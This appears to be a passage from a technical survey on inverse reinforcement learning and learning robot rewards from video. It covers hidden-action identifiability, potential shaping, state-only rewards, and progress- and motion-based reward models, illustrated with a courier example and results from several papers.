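A similar calculation with the skew gives the product m₁m₀, say 3, so the two averages must be 3 and 1, and people chose effort 80% of the time in the first period and 50% in the second. Matching each average to a choice requires a further assumption, and Hu and Xin assume that effort leads to better outcomes.

Hu and Xin applied the method to 142 US governors between 1950 and 2000, all serving four-year terms after which they could not stand for re-election. The recorded outcome was the logarithm of state spending per person. The estimated probability of shirking rose from 0.60 in the first year to 0.78 in the fourth. It rose from 0.82 to 0.97 for governors in their first term, and from 0.34 to 0.55 for those in their second. Hu and Xin also estimated what governors want, assuming that governors like higher spending and dislike effort,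 and found that first-term governors dislike effort more. They suggest that voters re-elect the more competent governors.

The rise in shirking is plausible, but the data can't confirm it because nobody observed the governors' effort. The model defines effort as whichever choice leads to higher spending, so a governor who worked hard to cut the budget would count as a shirker. The method also requires effort to have the same effect in every year of a term. If a governor's first budget is partly a predecessor's work, the model will treat the resulting difference in spending as a change in effort.

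Hu and Xin extend the method to allow for unrecorded personal traits, even ones that directly affect the outcome, if the data follow each person for at least five periods and meet some further conditions. That would help with the strong and weak gate-pushers in the courier example. A single outcome with only a few possible values, such as the parcel's location, doesn't contain enough information for the basic method, so in that case Hu and Xin use two recorded outcomes that each respond to the choice independently of the other.

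### Do the codes describe the agent?

Real videos include passers-by, shadows and camera movement as well as the person of interest. In *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) point out that different combinations of actions and outside causes can produce the same physical change, and that different physical changes can look the same on camera. They conclude that video alone can't in general determine the true action, and that a model should aim to summarise all the visible changes, with labels used at a later stage to match them to actions.

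Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that standard training makes the problem worse. They analyse a simplified model in which the next frame is the sum of the current frame, the effect of the action and background changes with other causes. The decoder receives only the current frame and the code, so it can get information about the background changes only through the code. They prove that if these changes vary enough, every code that minimises the reconstruction error carries some information about them.

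They then tested LAPA, a latent action model for robots, on pairs of clips in which different-looking robots make the same movements. The encoder received the current frame from one robot's clip and the next frame from the other's. The decoder received the same current frame and the encoder's code. If the code had described only the movement, the output should have shown the first robot after moving, but it looked like the second. On a standard measure of image similarity, the output's match to the first robot's next frame was 7.3 decibels lower than in ordinary reconstruction, while its match to the second robot's was only 1.9 decibels lower.

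This is a partial version of Lachapelle's useless solution, in which the code copies the next frame. LAPA's codes also come from a finite list, so limiting the codes isn't enough to recover the agent's action when the scene contains more than that action.

A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a code represents an action. Correctly predicting the action from the code isn't conclusive either, because the current state may be enough to predict it. For example, a robot arm that has just gripped an object will probably lift it. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Gain*, designed a test that accounts for this. They predict the robot's action from the state and the code together, then divide the error by the lower error of two baselines. One baseline uses only the state, and the other uses the state plus a fact that isn't an action, such as how far the recording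 has progressed. A ratio below 1 means that using the code predicts the action better than either baseline does.

They tested five published models on 49 demonstrations by a two-armed robot. They also ran simulations in which four different actions start from the same state, and measured how often the code led to the right one:

| Model | Error ratio, robot data | Right action out of four, simulation |
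|---|---|---|
| DiLA | 0.750 | 65.6% |
| LaWAM | 0.891 | 48.6% |
| LAPA | 0.922 | 50.4% |
| UniVLA | 1.009 | 25.4% |
| MVP-LAM | 1.095 | 26.8% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the codes of the last two models add almost nothing on this test. But Lee and colleagues describe MVP-LAM's codes as well aligned with actions. Both findings could be right, since a code can be correlated with the action simply because it reflects the state. Zhou and colleagues warn that a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a code contains no information about actions, because their test uses a linear predictor that could miss that information.

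LAPA does better than chance here, even though it copied much of the next frame in the other experiment. Its codes seem to mix the robot's action with the appearance of the scene.

Newer models try to separate the two. In *GeoLAM*, Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 19,860 hours of human video without action labels. During training, a second model estimates how points in the scene move in three dimensions, and the code has to predict this movement as well as the next frame. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) reports that a longer gap between the two frames made actions easier to decode in all three test domains, perhaps because more of the action's effect was visible.

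Models are getting better at recovering visible movements and kinds of action from video. On LARY, a benchmark that tests how well a model's codes reveal the actions in human and robot videos, *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) reports 71.77% accuracy at naming the action, against 70.75% for the best earlier latent action model. It also reports an average error of 0.25 in estimating robot movements, against 0.37.

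### What a few labels can add

Many of these methods still use some recordings with known actions. Lee and colleagues show that training the encoder to predict action labels makes its codes more consistent when the background changes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reports that a small number of labels can substantially improve the codes in scenes with distracting motion.

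Nam and colleagues used 32 labelled recordings to translate codes into the movements of simulated walking and running bodies. Their best model's codes were slightly harder to predict from the current frame than LAPO's, but gave much smaller errors when translated into actions. A code that a policy can easily copy may therefore be a poor guide to what the agent did.

When actions look the same in the unlabelled recordings, labels can show only how often the labelled people chose each one, not which one happened in a given recording. A model trained on labels from the original courier, who nearly always asks, will reasonably mark anyone else's successful delivery as a request too. For the earlier imitator, which swaps the probabilities of asking and taking, 98.75% of the model's labels for successful deliveries will be wrong.

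Small labelled sets also tend to miss rare actions. The original courier takes the key without asking in 1% of decisions, so a sample of 100 labelled decisions has a 37% chance of containing no such case. A model trained on a sample with no such case would have no label for taking the key.

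## Which rewards fit the same state changes

An observer who recovered all of the courier's actions still would not know the courier's reward, because people do some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to, and the two can look the same. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much about the reward remains undetermined when the observer knows the whole policy. Their theorem also lets us count what an observer loses by not seeing the actions.

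### With every action on record

The theorem uses the noisy-choice model and assumes that the observer knows the transition law T, the discount factor γ and the noise level λ. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then produces that policy and makes v(s) the value of being in each state:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′), summed over the next states s′.

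Most of the proof is rearrangement. In the noisy-choice model, the value of an action Q(s,a) equals λ log π(a|s) + V(s). It also equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so subtracting that discounted value from the first expression gives the reward. The harder step is to show that a reward built from an arbitrary v has v as its value function. Cao and colleagues look at the states where the gap between v and the reward's actual value function is smallest and largest. Because γ is below 1, the smallest gap can't be negative and the largest can't be positive, so the gap is zero everywhere.

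The policy therefore gives no information about v. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so one number per state remains free.

For the courier, let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and suppose that once the parcel is inside, the only action is to stay. The reward then has four numbers, and two of them are free. Here are two rewards that both make the courier ask 79% of the time, take 1% and wait 20%, with v(outside) set to 0:

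| Choice of v | Asking | Taking | Waiting | Staying, parcel inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(inside) = 0 | −0.24 | −4.61 | −1.61 | 0 |
| v(inside) = 4 | −2.04 | −6.41 | −1.61 | 2 |

In the first row, the courier gains nothing from having the parcel inside and prefers asking to the other options. In the second, the courier dislikes asking but does it to get the parcel in. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly treat v as constant, as in the first row, and so assume a short-sighted demonstrator.

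Asking scores 4.37 points more than taking in both rows. This difference is ln 79, where 79 is how many times more often the courier asks than takes. The two actions have the same effect on the parcel, so the terms containing v cancel. From a full record, we can tell exactly how much this courier prefers asking to taking, but not whether the courier cares about the parcel.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the theorem to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved a version of it in 2002. The freedom it describes is called potential shaping, which adds a bonus for arriving in a state and cancels it with a penalty for being there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards for situations the demonstrator never encounters are also undetermined.

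### Removing the actions

The count for state-only data follows from the same theorem. We still assume that the transition law is known. For each state s, let T_s be the matrix with one row per action, where each row lists the probabilities of the next states. State-only data determine only the average of these rows, weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

Changing the policy in state s by a small amount δ(a) for each action a leaves the record the same if Σ δ(a) T(s′|s,a) = 0 for every next state s′. The number of independent changes of this kind is the number of actions minus the rank of T_s, where the rank is the number of rows left after dropping any that are weighted combinations of the others. These changes keep the total probability at 1 because every row adds up to 1, and they are always possible because the noisy-choice model gives every action some probability.

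Each policy that fits the record can go into the theorem with any choice of v, and different combinations give different rewards. So the number of free numbers is

(number of states) + Σ (number of actions in s − rank of T_s), summed over the states s.

The first term is there even with full data. The second is the price of not seeing the actions.

At the gate, asking and taking both have the row (0.1, 0.9), which gives the chances that the parcel ends up outside and inside. Waiting has the row (1, 0). These three rows form a matrix of rank 2, so the gate adds 3 − 2 = 1 free number. Staying inside adds none, so the total rises from two to three.

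The record can leave an extra number free even when no two actions have the same effects. If the courier could also ask half-heartedly and succeed 45% of the time, that action's row would be the average of the rows for asking properly and waiting, and would add another free number. The rank also can't exceed the number of possible next states in the record, so if someone has fifty possible actions and the record has only two possible next states, at least 48 extra numbers are free in the current state. But if the effects of all the actions are linearly independent, the record determines the policy, and hiding the actions loses no information.

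The courier's extra free number is the preference between asking and taking. The delivery rate of 72% fixes their combined probability at 0.8, but the record says nothing about how that 0.8 divides. With λ = 1,

r(ask) − r(take) = ln(π(ask)/π(take)).

The difference is 4.37 if the courier asks 79 times as often as they take, and −4.37 if the ratio is reversed. Every difference, however large, fits the record equally well.

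### When only states count

A state-only reward gives the same score to everything the courier might do outside the gate. Asking and taking also have the same effects, so the noisy-choice model gives each a probability of 0.4. The courier asks twice as often as they wait, so γ × 0.9 × (v(inside) − v(outside)) = ln 2, which makes having the parcel inside worth 2.38 points more per step than having it outside. Of the three free numbers, only one remains, a constant added to every state's reward, and it never affects behaviour.

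This works in many cases besides the gate. When the reward is the same for every action in a state, the noisy-choice probabilities depend only on where the actions lead. For any recorded mixture of next states, at most one policy has this form, and it is the most varied policy that fits the mixture. At the gate, it is the same 40/40/20 policy that Yang and colleagues' reward for variety would favour. An observer who assumes a state-only reward can therefore recover the whole policy from the states, and the reward is exactly as identifiable as it would be if the actions had been recorded.

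The assumption is also convenient in practice. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) shows that its fitting method can run on demonstrations that contain only the visited states, provided the reward is state-only. Even if such a method were given the courier's actions, the best-fitting state-only reward would still imply 0.4 and 0.4, because it cannot favour one action over another with the same effects.

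An observer who assumes a state-only reward would conclude that the courier doesn't mind whether a key is borrowed or taken. That conclusion could be mistaken for a finding, but it comes from the assumption, because the record contains nothing on the subject. Someone who had the actions could catch the mistake. Under a state-only reward, λ times the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities must equal the discounted difference in value between the states they lead to. For asking and taking, the first quantity is 4.37 and the second is zero, so no state-only reward fits. Without the actions, every delivery rate between 0 and 0.9 fits some state-only reward, so the parcel record can never be evidence against the assumption.

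### The case for state-only rewards

Researchers favoured state-only rewards because they wanted rewards that would still predict or produce sensible behaviour after the environment changed, which was a good reason and had little to do with missing data. Economists call this concern the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so patterns estimated under the old rules can be misleading.

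Both rewards in the table perfectly fit the state changes seen with the old lock, but they can lead to different behaviour once the lock is changed. Suppose the courier knows that the neighbour's key no longer opens the gate. Under the first reward, the courier still asks for the key 79% of the time. Under the second, the courier asks 39% of the time and mostly waits.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a learner should therefore keep shaping out of the reward. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, much as GAIL does, but builds the classifier from two parts. One part is a reward that can depend on the state alone. The other absorbs the shaping, and the learner discards it afterwards. They proved that, in a deterministic world where the true reward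 depends only on the state, the first part recovers the true reward and the second recovers the value function, each up to a constant.

On small random problems with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. A version whose reward could depend on actions learned a shaped reward instead, and after the transition law changed, it did only slightly better than acting at random. In a larger test, a simulated ant demonstrated running, and the learner then had to move a body with two legs shrunk and disabled. The state-only reward produced a crawl on the hind legs that scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward. A policy copied by GAIL scored −59 and didn't move forward.

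These results are strong for the tasks they cover, where the aim was to get somewhere. Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward which works under every possible transition law must be state-only, but their proof assumes that the true reward is state-only, so it is not a general argument against rewards for actions. If the courier dislikes taking keys, the courier's own reward, including that dislike, transfers to any gate. Restricting the reward to states also cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892 on a simulated running task where the environment did not change.

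Even when the true reward depends only on the state, it can't always be recovered. Fu and colleagues require a chain of links between all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step. Cao and colleagues found this condition too loosely stated. If the demonstrator has only one action and chance determines the next state, all the states may be linked even though there are no choices to learn from. The condition is necessary and sufficient for recovering the reward when the world is deterministic, or when each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states. In general, the test is whether some non-constant function v of the state would make the actions within each state look equally good. If so, the reward can't be recovered, because adding v to the value function wouldn't change any choice.

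The example of a worker who strictly alternates day and night shifts fails the test. Adding one point to every day and subtracting 1/γ points from every night changes no decision, because a night follows every day and its penalty, discounted by γ, cancels the day's extra point.

### Watching the same values under different conditions

There is a way to remove the shaping without assuming that actions don't matter. If two people have the same reward but live under different transition laws, or discount the future differently, the theorem applies to each of them. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives

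λ log π₁(a|s) − λ log π₂(a|s) = [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)] − [v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′)].

When the actions are recorded, the left side is known and the right side is linear in the unknown values. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different situations determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to calculate whether the situations differ enough. The equations form a matrix with two columns for each state, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank is one less than its number of columns. The courier has two states, so the matrix has four columns and its rank must be 3. The old and new locks together give a rank of 3, so observing the courier after the change of lock would distinguish the two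 rewards in the table.

Observing a second courier who has the same reward but a different level of patience can be enough to tell the two candidate rewards apart. If the second courier cared nothing for the future, they would ask 79% of the time under the first reward and 39% under the second. Rolland and colleagues point out that two discount rates in one environment identify a reward under the same condition that identifies a state-only reward from one person. Observing a second, less patient courier therefore substitutes for the assumption that the reward depends only on states.

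A known deadline can also help an observer separate immediate reward from future reward. Cao and colleagues show that changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches can make this possible if preferences stay the same over time, the observer knows the reward for the final outcome, and the actions vary enough in their effects.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state evolves on its own, like the weather, observing any number of people in any number of environments won't identify the full reward. For example, a courier's choices can show whether they mind asking in the rain, but not how much they would like the rain to stop, because nothing they do affects it.

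An observer doesn't always need the full reward, though. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which a reward that fits two people's behaviour produces the right behaviour in a particular third environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, for environments in general, the observer has to recover the reward up to a constant, not just up to shaping.

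Researchers can narrow down the reward further if they can choose the agent's environments, as a psychologist might rearrange a mouse's maze. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), which uses this example, separates ambiguity about the reward's units from ambiguity that comes from running too few experiments. No experiment can remove the first kind, but it doesn't matter. A small number of well-chosen environments removes the second kind if the reward depends only on the state and the agent always acts optimally.

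The newest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), presents an efficient way to choose environments. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one expected to give the most information about whatever is still uncertain. After n rounds, the error across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and this rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each demonstration includes the actions.

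When the actions are missing, how much of this can still be learned depends on how the actions affect the recorded state. At the courier's gate, the parcel record depends on the two rewards only through the sum exp(r(ask)) + exp(r(take)). This is true at any discount rate, and in any environment where asking and taking move the parcel equally well. Records from two couriers with different patience would still reveal how much they value a delivered parcel, compared with waiting and with trying in general, but adding more such couriers wouldn't reveal whether they would rather ask or take. Hu and Xin's work on hidden effort has the same limit, since their method fails if effort and shirking lead to the same average outcome.

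The change of lock is no longer informative. The parcel now stays outside whatever the courier does, so the record is the same for a courier who keeps asking and one who gives up.

It would help, however, if the neighbour started refusing half of all requests, so that asking worked 45% of the time while taking still worked 90% of the time. The first reward in the table could then be compared with a copy that has the scores for asking and taking swapped. The courier who prefers asking would deliver 36% of parcels and the one who prefers taking would deliver 72%, so their outcomes would differ even though their actions are still unseen.

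Even so, the observer needs at least three environments, compared with two when the actions are recorded, because the courier's reward has three unknown differences and each environment yields only one number, the delivery rate. Someone also has to find or create suitable environments. Villin and colleagues have in mind a laboratory that can easily change an object's friction or weight before a person demonstrates a task. An observer working from an archive of old videos can't change the conditions and has to hope that the archive includes people for whom asking and taking worked differently.

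### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the transition law, the discount factor and the form of people's mistakes, but nobody knows these exactly for real people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can be when the assumptions are slightly off. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

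They show that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, no limit below 0.5 on the error can be guaranteed, and they describe 0.5 as a very large distance. The same result holds if the transition law is even slightly wrong. Both results apply to the noisy-choice model and to perfectly optimal behaviour.

The reason is that v can be chosen freely in each state. If v(inside) is 400 instead of 4, the formula gives a reward of 200 per step for having the parcel inside and about −180 for asking. With γ = 0.5, these large numbers cancel and the courier still waits 20% of the time, so the behaviour gives no reason to prefer the smaller reward. But if γ is really 0.49, the larger reward makes the courier wait 99% of the time, and if γ is 0.51, the courier hardly ever waits.

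A third result concerns the small errors that are unavoidable when an observer estimates a policy from a limited sample. In any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, two nearly opposite rewards can produce nearly identical policies. For example, a courier who prefers asking by 0.02 points asks in 50.5% of attempts, and one who prefers taking by 0.02 points asks in 49.5%, so an observer could easily confuse them. This hardly matters if a robot then behaves with the same amount of noise as the courier, but a robot that maximises the inferred reward would take the key every time if the observer mistook the first courier for the second.

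By contrast, an error in λ does no harm by this measure, because it multiplies the whole reward by a constant and doesn't change the ranking of policies. This differs from the earlier finding that overestimating a person's rationality is particularly harmful, probably because Skalse and Abate assume the observer knows the policy exactly. With little data, λ also determines how much weight the observer puts on each choice, and an observer who sets it too low will read too much into a few mistakes.

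These worst cases show that large errors are possible, but not how often they occur. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of candidate rewards might exclude the worst ones, though the true reward then has to be in the set. The courier's state-only reward shows how this can help. If the observer believes that attempts succeed 95% of the time when the real figure is 90%, the estimated probability of trying falls from 0.80 to 0.76, and the estimated value of having the parcel inside falls from 2.38 to 1.89. The restriction to state-only rewards keeps the error moderate when the mistake about the success rate is moderate, but it also excludes this courier's true reward, which distinguishes asking from taking.

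*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that removing all such errors is unrealistic, except possibly in very narrow domains. State-only data make an error in the transition law more likely, because the observer can't check the law by counting how often each action leads to each state. If the law comes from a simulator or a guess, an error in it can spread to the whole reward.

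## Rewards learned from video of people

Inverse reinforcement learning requires a list of actions and a transition law, and a video of someone in a kitchen includes neither. Roboticists usually pick a feature of the video that tends to accompany success and use it directly as a reward instead of inferring one. Common features are the order of the frames, the time left until the end, and how objects move next. Each involves an assumption about what the person wanted.

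### Later frames as progress

In a video of someone completing a task, a late frame usually shows more of the task done than an early one. Rank2Reward, an earlier method described in *Event2Reward* (2026), learned this ordering from expert videos. Newer systems start from a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, adapted the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each training video and labelled them in order from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They then trained three versions. One estimates how far a task has progressed in a given frame, one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal, and one judges whether the task is complete.

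The progress version came within 0.2 of the label on 50.58% of test frames, compared with 41.95% for Qwen3-VL without the extra training. When it supplied the reward for a simulated robot, the success rate rose from 55.62% to 58.94%, while the simulator's own reward gave 60.69%. That gain is barely larger than the two or three points by which a policy's score varied between evaluations, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward.

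The results on real robots are more convincing. Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them, and retrained the robot by cloning mostly the high-scoring ones. Success rose on every task, from 38% to 57% for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl and from 8% to 88% for pulling a tissue from a box. Using scores from the original Qwen3-VL lowered success on two of the four tasks. But only two of the 24 data sources show people, and most of the others are recordings of robots, so we can learn little from these results about human video in particular.

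Using frame order to measure progress assumes that each action brought the person closer to what they wanted, so no action can lower the score.

### Time left until the goal

Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP), which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses human videos to train a model to estimate how far an image is from a goal image, based on the number of frames between them. Someone then gives the robot a picture of the finished task, and the robot's reward increases as its camera image gets closer to that picture.

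Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, set out when the time left is the right measure of value. Suppose a person loses one point at every step until the goal, each action has a predictable result, and the person always takes the quickest route. In a video of T frames, the value of frame t is then

V(t) = −(T − t).

The image must also show how far along the task is. This mechanism therefore assumes that the person wanted to finish as soon as possible, and that each additional second was equally bad for them.

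TimeRewarder doesn't need a goal image. It learns to predict the time between any two frames, negative if they are in reverse order, and rewards the robot at each step with the predicted time between its last two images. If these predictions are consistent, they add up to the predicted time between the first image and the last, whatever happened in between. Apart from discounting, the reward is then potential shaping, which can speed up learning but can't favour one route over another. Liu and colleagues add a separate success signal that defines what counts as finishing.

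The method works well as a learning aid. It beat all the rival methods on nine of ten simulated tasks, with 100 videos of each task. Scripted programs gave those demonstrations, but Liu and colleagues also tried human video on three of the tasks. Success rates were low with only twenty human videos or only one simulated demonstration, but substantially higher with both.

### The next motion of objects

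Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, don't estimate how much of the task is left. They predict what should happen next:

1. They collect clips of people doing one task, such as opening a microwave, from two large collections filmed with head-mounted cameras, Ego4D and EPIC-Kitchens.
2. Software finds the relevant objects in each clip and tracks points on them from frame to frame.
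3. A model learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame, given the image, the points and how much of the clip has passed.
4. When the robot practises, the same software tracks the objects it handles. The reward is higher when they move in the predicted direction.

Each point scores max(cos θ, 0), where θ is the angle between its predicted and actual motion. The score is 1 if the point moves in exactly the predicted direction, 0.5 if it is 60 degrees off, and 0 if it is 90 degrees or more off. The reward combines these scores into a value from 0 to 1.

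Verghese and Atkeson tested this reward on a real robot arm. For each task they trained a starting policy on ten demonstrations and then let the robot practise for 100 attempts, which took an hour or so. These are the average success rates over three runs:

| Reward during practice | Open microwave | Fold cloth | Wipe counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 45.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| VIP | 23.3% | 8.3% | 21.7% |
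| Motion prediction | 76.7% | 73.3% | 56.7% |

Practising with VIP's reward made the robot worse. In one failed attempt it missed the microwave's handle and pulled back anyway. VIP still gave some reward, because the arm was making roughly the right movements, while the motion-prediction reward was zero because the microwave hadn't moved. In one run of the cloth task, VIP's reward led the robot to skip picking up the cloth and move its gripper straight to where the fold should end.

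There were only three runs, and the results varied a lot between them. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because VIP is a general model that works from any goal picture, while Verghese and Atkeson trained a new motion model for each task. But the microwave example shows why their reward is harder to earn by making the right movements without completing the task.

Verghese and Atkeson describe the predicted motion as the demonstrators' short-term preferences. This assumes that people usually move objects the way they want them to move, so a clumsy movement that most people make would count as a preference too. The reward also ignores speed, so at each step, easing a door shut scores the same as slamming it.

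### Detours, repairs, waiting and pastimes

These assumptions fit a short clip of someone opening a microwave, but much of what people do is less direct.

**Detours.** Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches out to open a drawer and later draws back after putting something inside. The two moments look the same, but they are four steps and one step from the end. A model given one frame at a time will predict the average, 2.5, for both. *ProgressCompass* (2026) describes a similar problem with repeated actions, where eight presses of a button all get nearly the same score.

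Sometimes a robot or a person has to back away from an object to get a better grip. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that backing away can count as a setback under a measure of distance to the goal, while a score based on frame order can reward it whether or not it helps.

People also interrupt their tasks. If someone stops for 20 seconds to answer the phone, a time-distance method lowers the value of every earlier moment by 20 seconds. Verghese and Atkeson's reward is less sensitive to this because it is computed separately for each step.

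When progress is scored by frame order, later frames get higher scores. If a person drops a cup, sweeps up the pieces and fetches another, the broken cup therefore scores higher than the whole cup the person held before the drop. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) corrects such labels for a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. Its 3,156 recordings include 418 marked errors, such as dropped objects and missed grasps, and every recording ends in success.

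During an error, their label falls as fast as it had been rising, but not below zero, and afterwards it climbs again. If progress has reached 0.4 at a rate of 0.01 per frame, an error lasting 20 frames lowers it to 0.2. This is more sensible than letting the label rise during errors, but the rule doesn't account for how serious an error is. At the same point in a task, dropping a bottle lowers the label as much as closing the gripper on nothing if the two errors last equally long.

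*ProgressFlip* (2026) is more cautious. It treats a failure as evidence that progress fell, but not of how far it fell, and trains the model only to predict a fall of at least some minimum size. Both methods depend on people to show where something went wrong, either by marking errors or by taking over from the robot. Marking errors in a stranger's home video requires knowing what the stranger was trying to do.

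Current models often miss setbacks even when they are given the task. Liang and colleagues tested 27 systems on 1,117 videos of real robots, labelled with the robot's actual progress at each moment. GPT-6.1 Sol, shown each video as a sequence, had the best F1 score for detecting when progress fell. It caught 24% of the drops, and 74% of the drops it reported were real. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks over the shelf. Five of nine systems lowered their progress score when the shelf fell, and two of the others ended with a higher score than before.

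A common test of these systems hides the problem because it measures how well scores rise with time in successful videos. Liang and colleagues point out that a clock would get a perfect result on this test without any input from the video. The progress version of Wu and colleagues' model did poorly even on this test, and its output didn't change on about three quarters of the transitions where progress had changed. Its coarse scale is probably part of the reason, since each step covers a tenth of the task and the transitions were one second long.

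**Waiting for permission.** Suppose a film of the courier lasts 100 seconds. The courier asks for the key after 20 seconds, the neighbour brings it after 70, and the parcel is inside at the end. If each frame is labelled by its position in the film, the wait starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.7, so half the labelled progress happens while the courier stands still. The frames during the wait look almost the same but have very different labels, so a model that sees single frames can learn only an imprecise score for them.

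If taking the key would have avoided the 50-second wait, a time-distance method that subtracts one point per second scores asking 50 points lower than taking the key. It therefore treats the courier's patience as inefficiency.

Verghese and Atkeson's method would probably discard the wait for the neighbour's reply, because it removes frames in which nothing moves more than half a pixel and trims parts of clips where the relevant objects are out of sight. The robot would still be penalised for waiting. Verghese and Atkeson found that a robot earning positive rewards avoided finishing, because finishing ended the rewards, so they subtracted 1 from every step's reward. A robot waiting for an answer would therefore lose a full point at each step in which no relevant object moved, until the neighbour replied.

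**Things people do for their own sake.** Someone plays the guitar for ten minutes and then puts it back on its stand. Frame order gives the highest score to the guitar back on its stand, and a time-distance method penalizes every second of playing. A robot given a picture of the final scene as its goal could succeed by never picking up the guitar. Motion prediction does better because it rewards moving the guitar as the player did, but it doesn't distinguish playing for enjoyment from practising for an exam. Wu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Verghese and Atkeson all measured success by whether a robot completed a task, so their tests couldn't reveal this kind of mistake.

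### What the footage leaves out

A camera misses much of the burden an action puts on the person doing it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave it unclear how heavy the object is, how much friction it has and whether something is touching it. An observer may therefore be unable to tell a heavy box from an empty one. A time-distance method assigns the same penalty to carrying either box for ten seconds, though carrying the heavy one may be exhausting.

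Speech can be lost even when the film has a soundtrack. Wu and colleagues' models receive images and a written description of the task, and Verghese and Atkeson's model receives images, the tracked points and the time. Neither set of inputs includes sound, so both would leave out the courier's request for the key and the neighbour's agreement.

Consent is even harder to capture, because the neighbour may have agreed days before filming began. None of the real-robot tasks in either study involves a person whose agreement is needed, so these experiments offer no evidence that a learned reward would distinguish borrowing from taking.

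Sometimes the important event is out of view. Liang and colleagues found that none of the systems they tested could report that it lacked the evidence to judge. When the camera showed nothing of the task, most of the systems that compare two images still reported progress. Extra cameras helped several of the systems that accept separate views.

People also choose what to film and what to keep. Verghese and Atkeson observe that large collections of human video mostly contain successful demonstrations. Robot data have the same bias. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers who train by imitation filter out failures.

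In the courier example, an observer who saw the full record and assumed a state-only reward valued a delivered parcel at 2.38 points per step. If only films of successful deliveries survive, the courier seems to try every time and never fail. In the noisy-choice model, no finite reward makes anyone try every time, so the estimated value of a delivery keeps growing as more clips arrive. The missing clips would also include those where the neighbour refused and the courier went away, which are the best evidence of whether the courier respects a refusal.

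### The case for ignoring how people do it

Robots' bodies differ from people's, and Gao and colleagues note that one arm may be unable to make a motion that another can. A reward for matching the motion of a person's hand could therefore be impossible to earn, or could reward the wrong thing. But a microwave door swings the same way whoever opens it. Verghese and Atkeson therefore reward the motion of objects, so that the robot matches the outcomes of human actions rather than the actions themselves.

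Their results support this. VIP's mistake with the cloth came from tracking the arm's position instead of the cloth. In another test, they removed the step that picks out the relevant objects, so the model had to predict the motion of everything in the scene. The reward became noisier and the simulated robot learned more slowly. But the change also removed their correction for camera movement, so it isn't clear how much of the harm came from the extra detail.

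*ProgressCompass* reports that telling five progress models which step of the task was under way cut their errors by about four fifths. Liang and colleagues found that most systems have trouble detecting when a robot puts an object in the wrong place, because a wrong placement looks like progress until someone checks it against the instructions. A model can first write out the steps of a task and then score progress against them, but if it gets the steps wrong, it will produce a smooth score for the wrong procedure.

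People also care about how a robot does a task. Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with human judgements of robot videos. When choosing the better of two attempts at picking up and placing objects, the models' choices matched people's 72% to 77% of the time. For tool use, the figure was only 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one of the researchers' own videos, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores.

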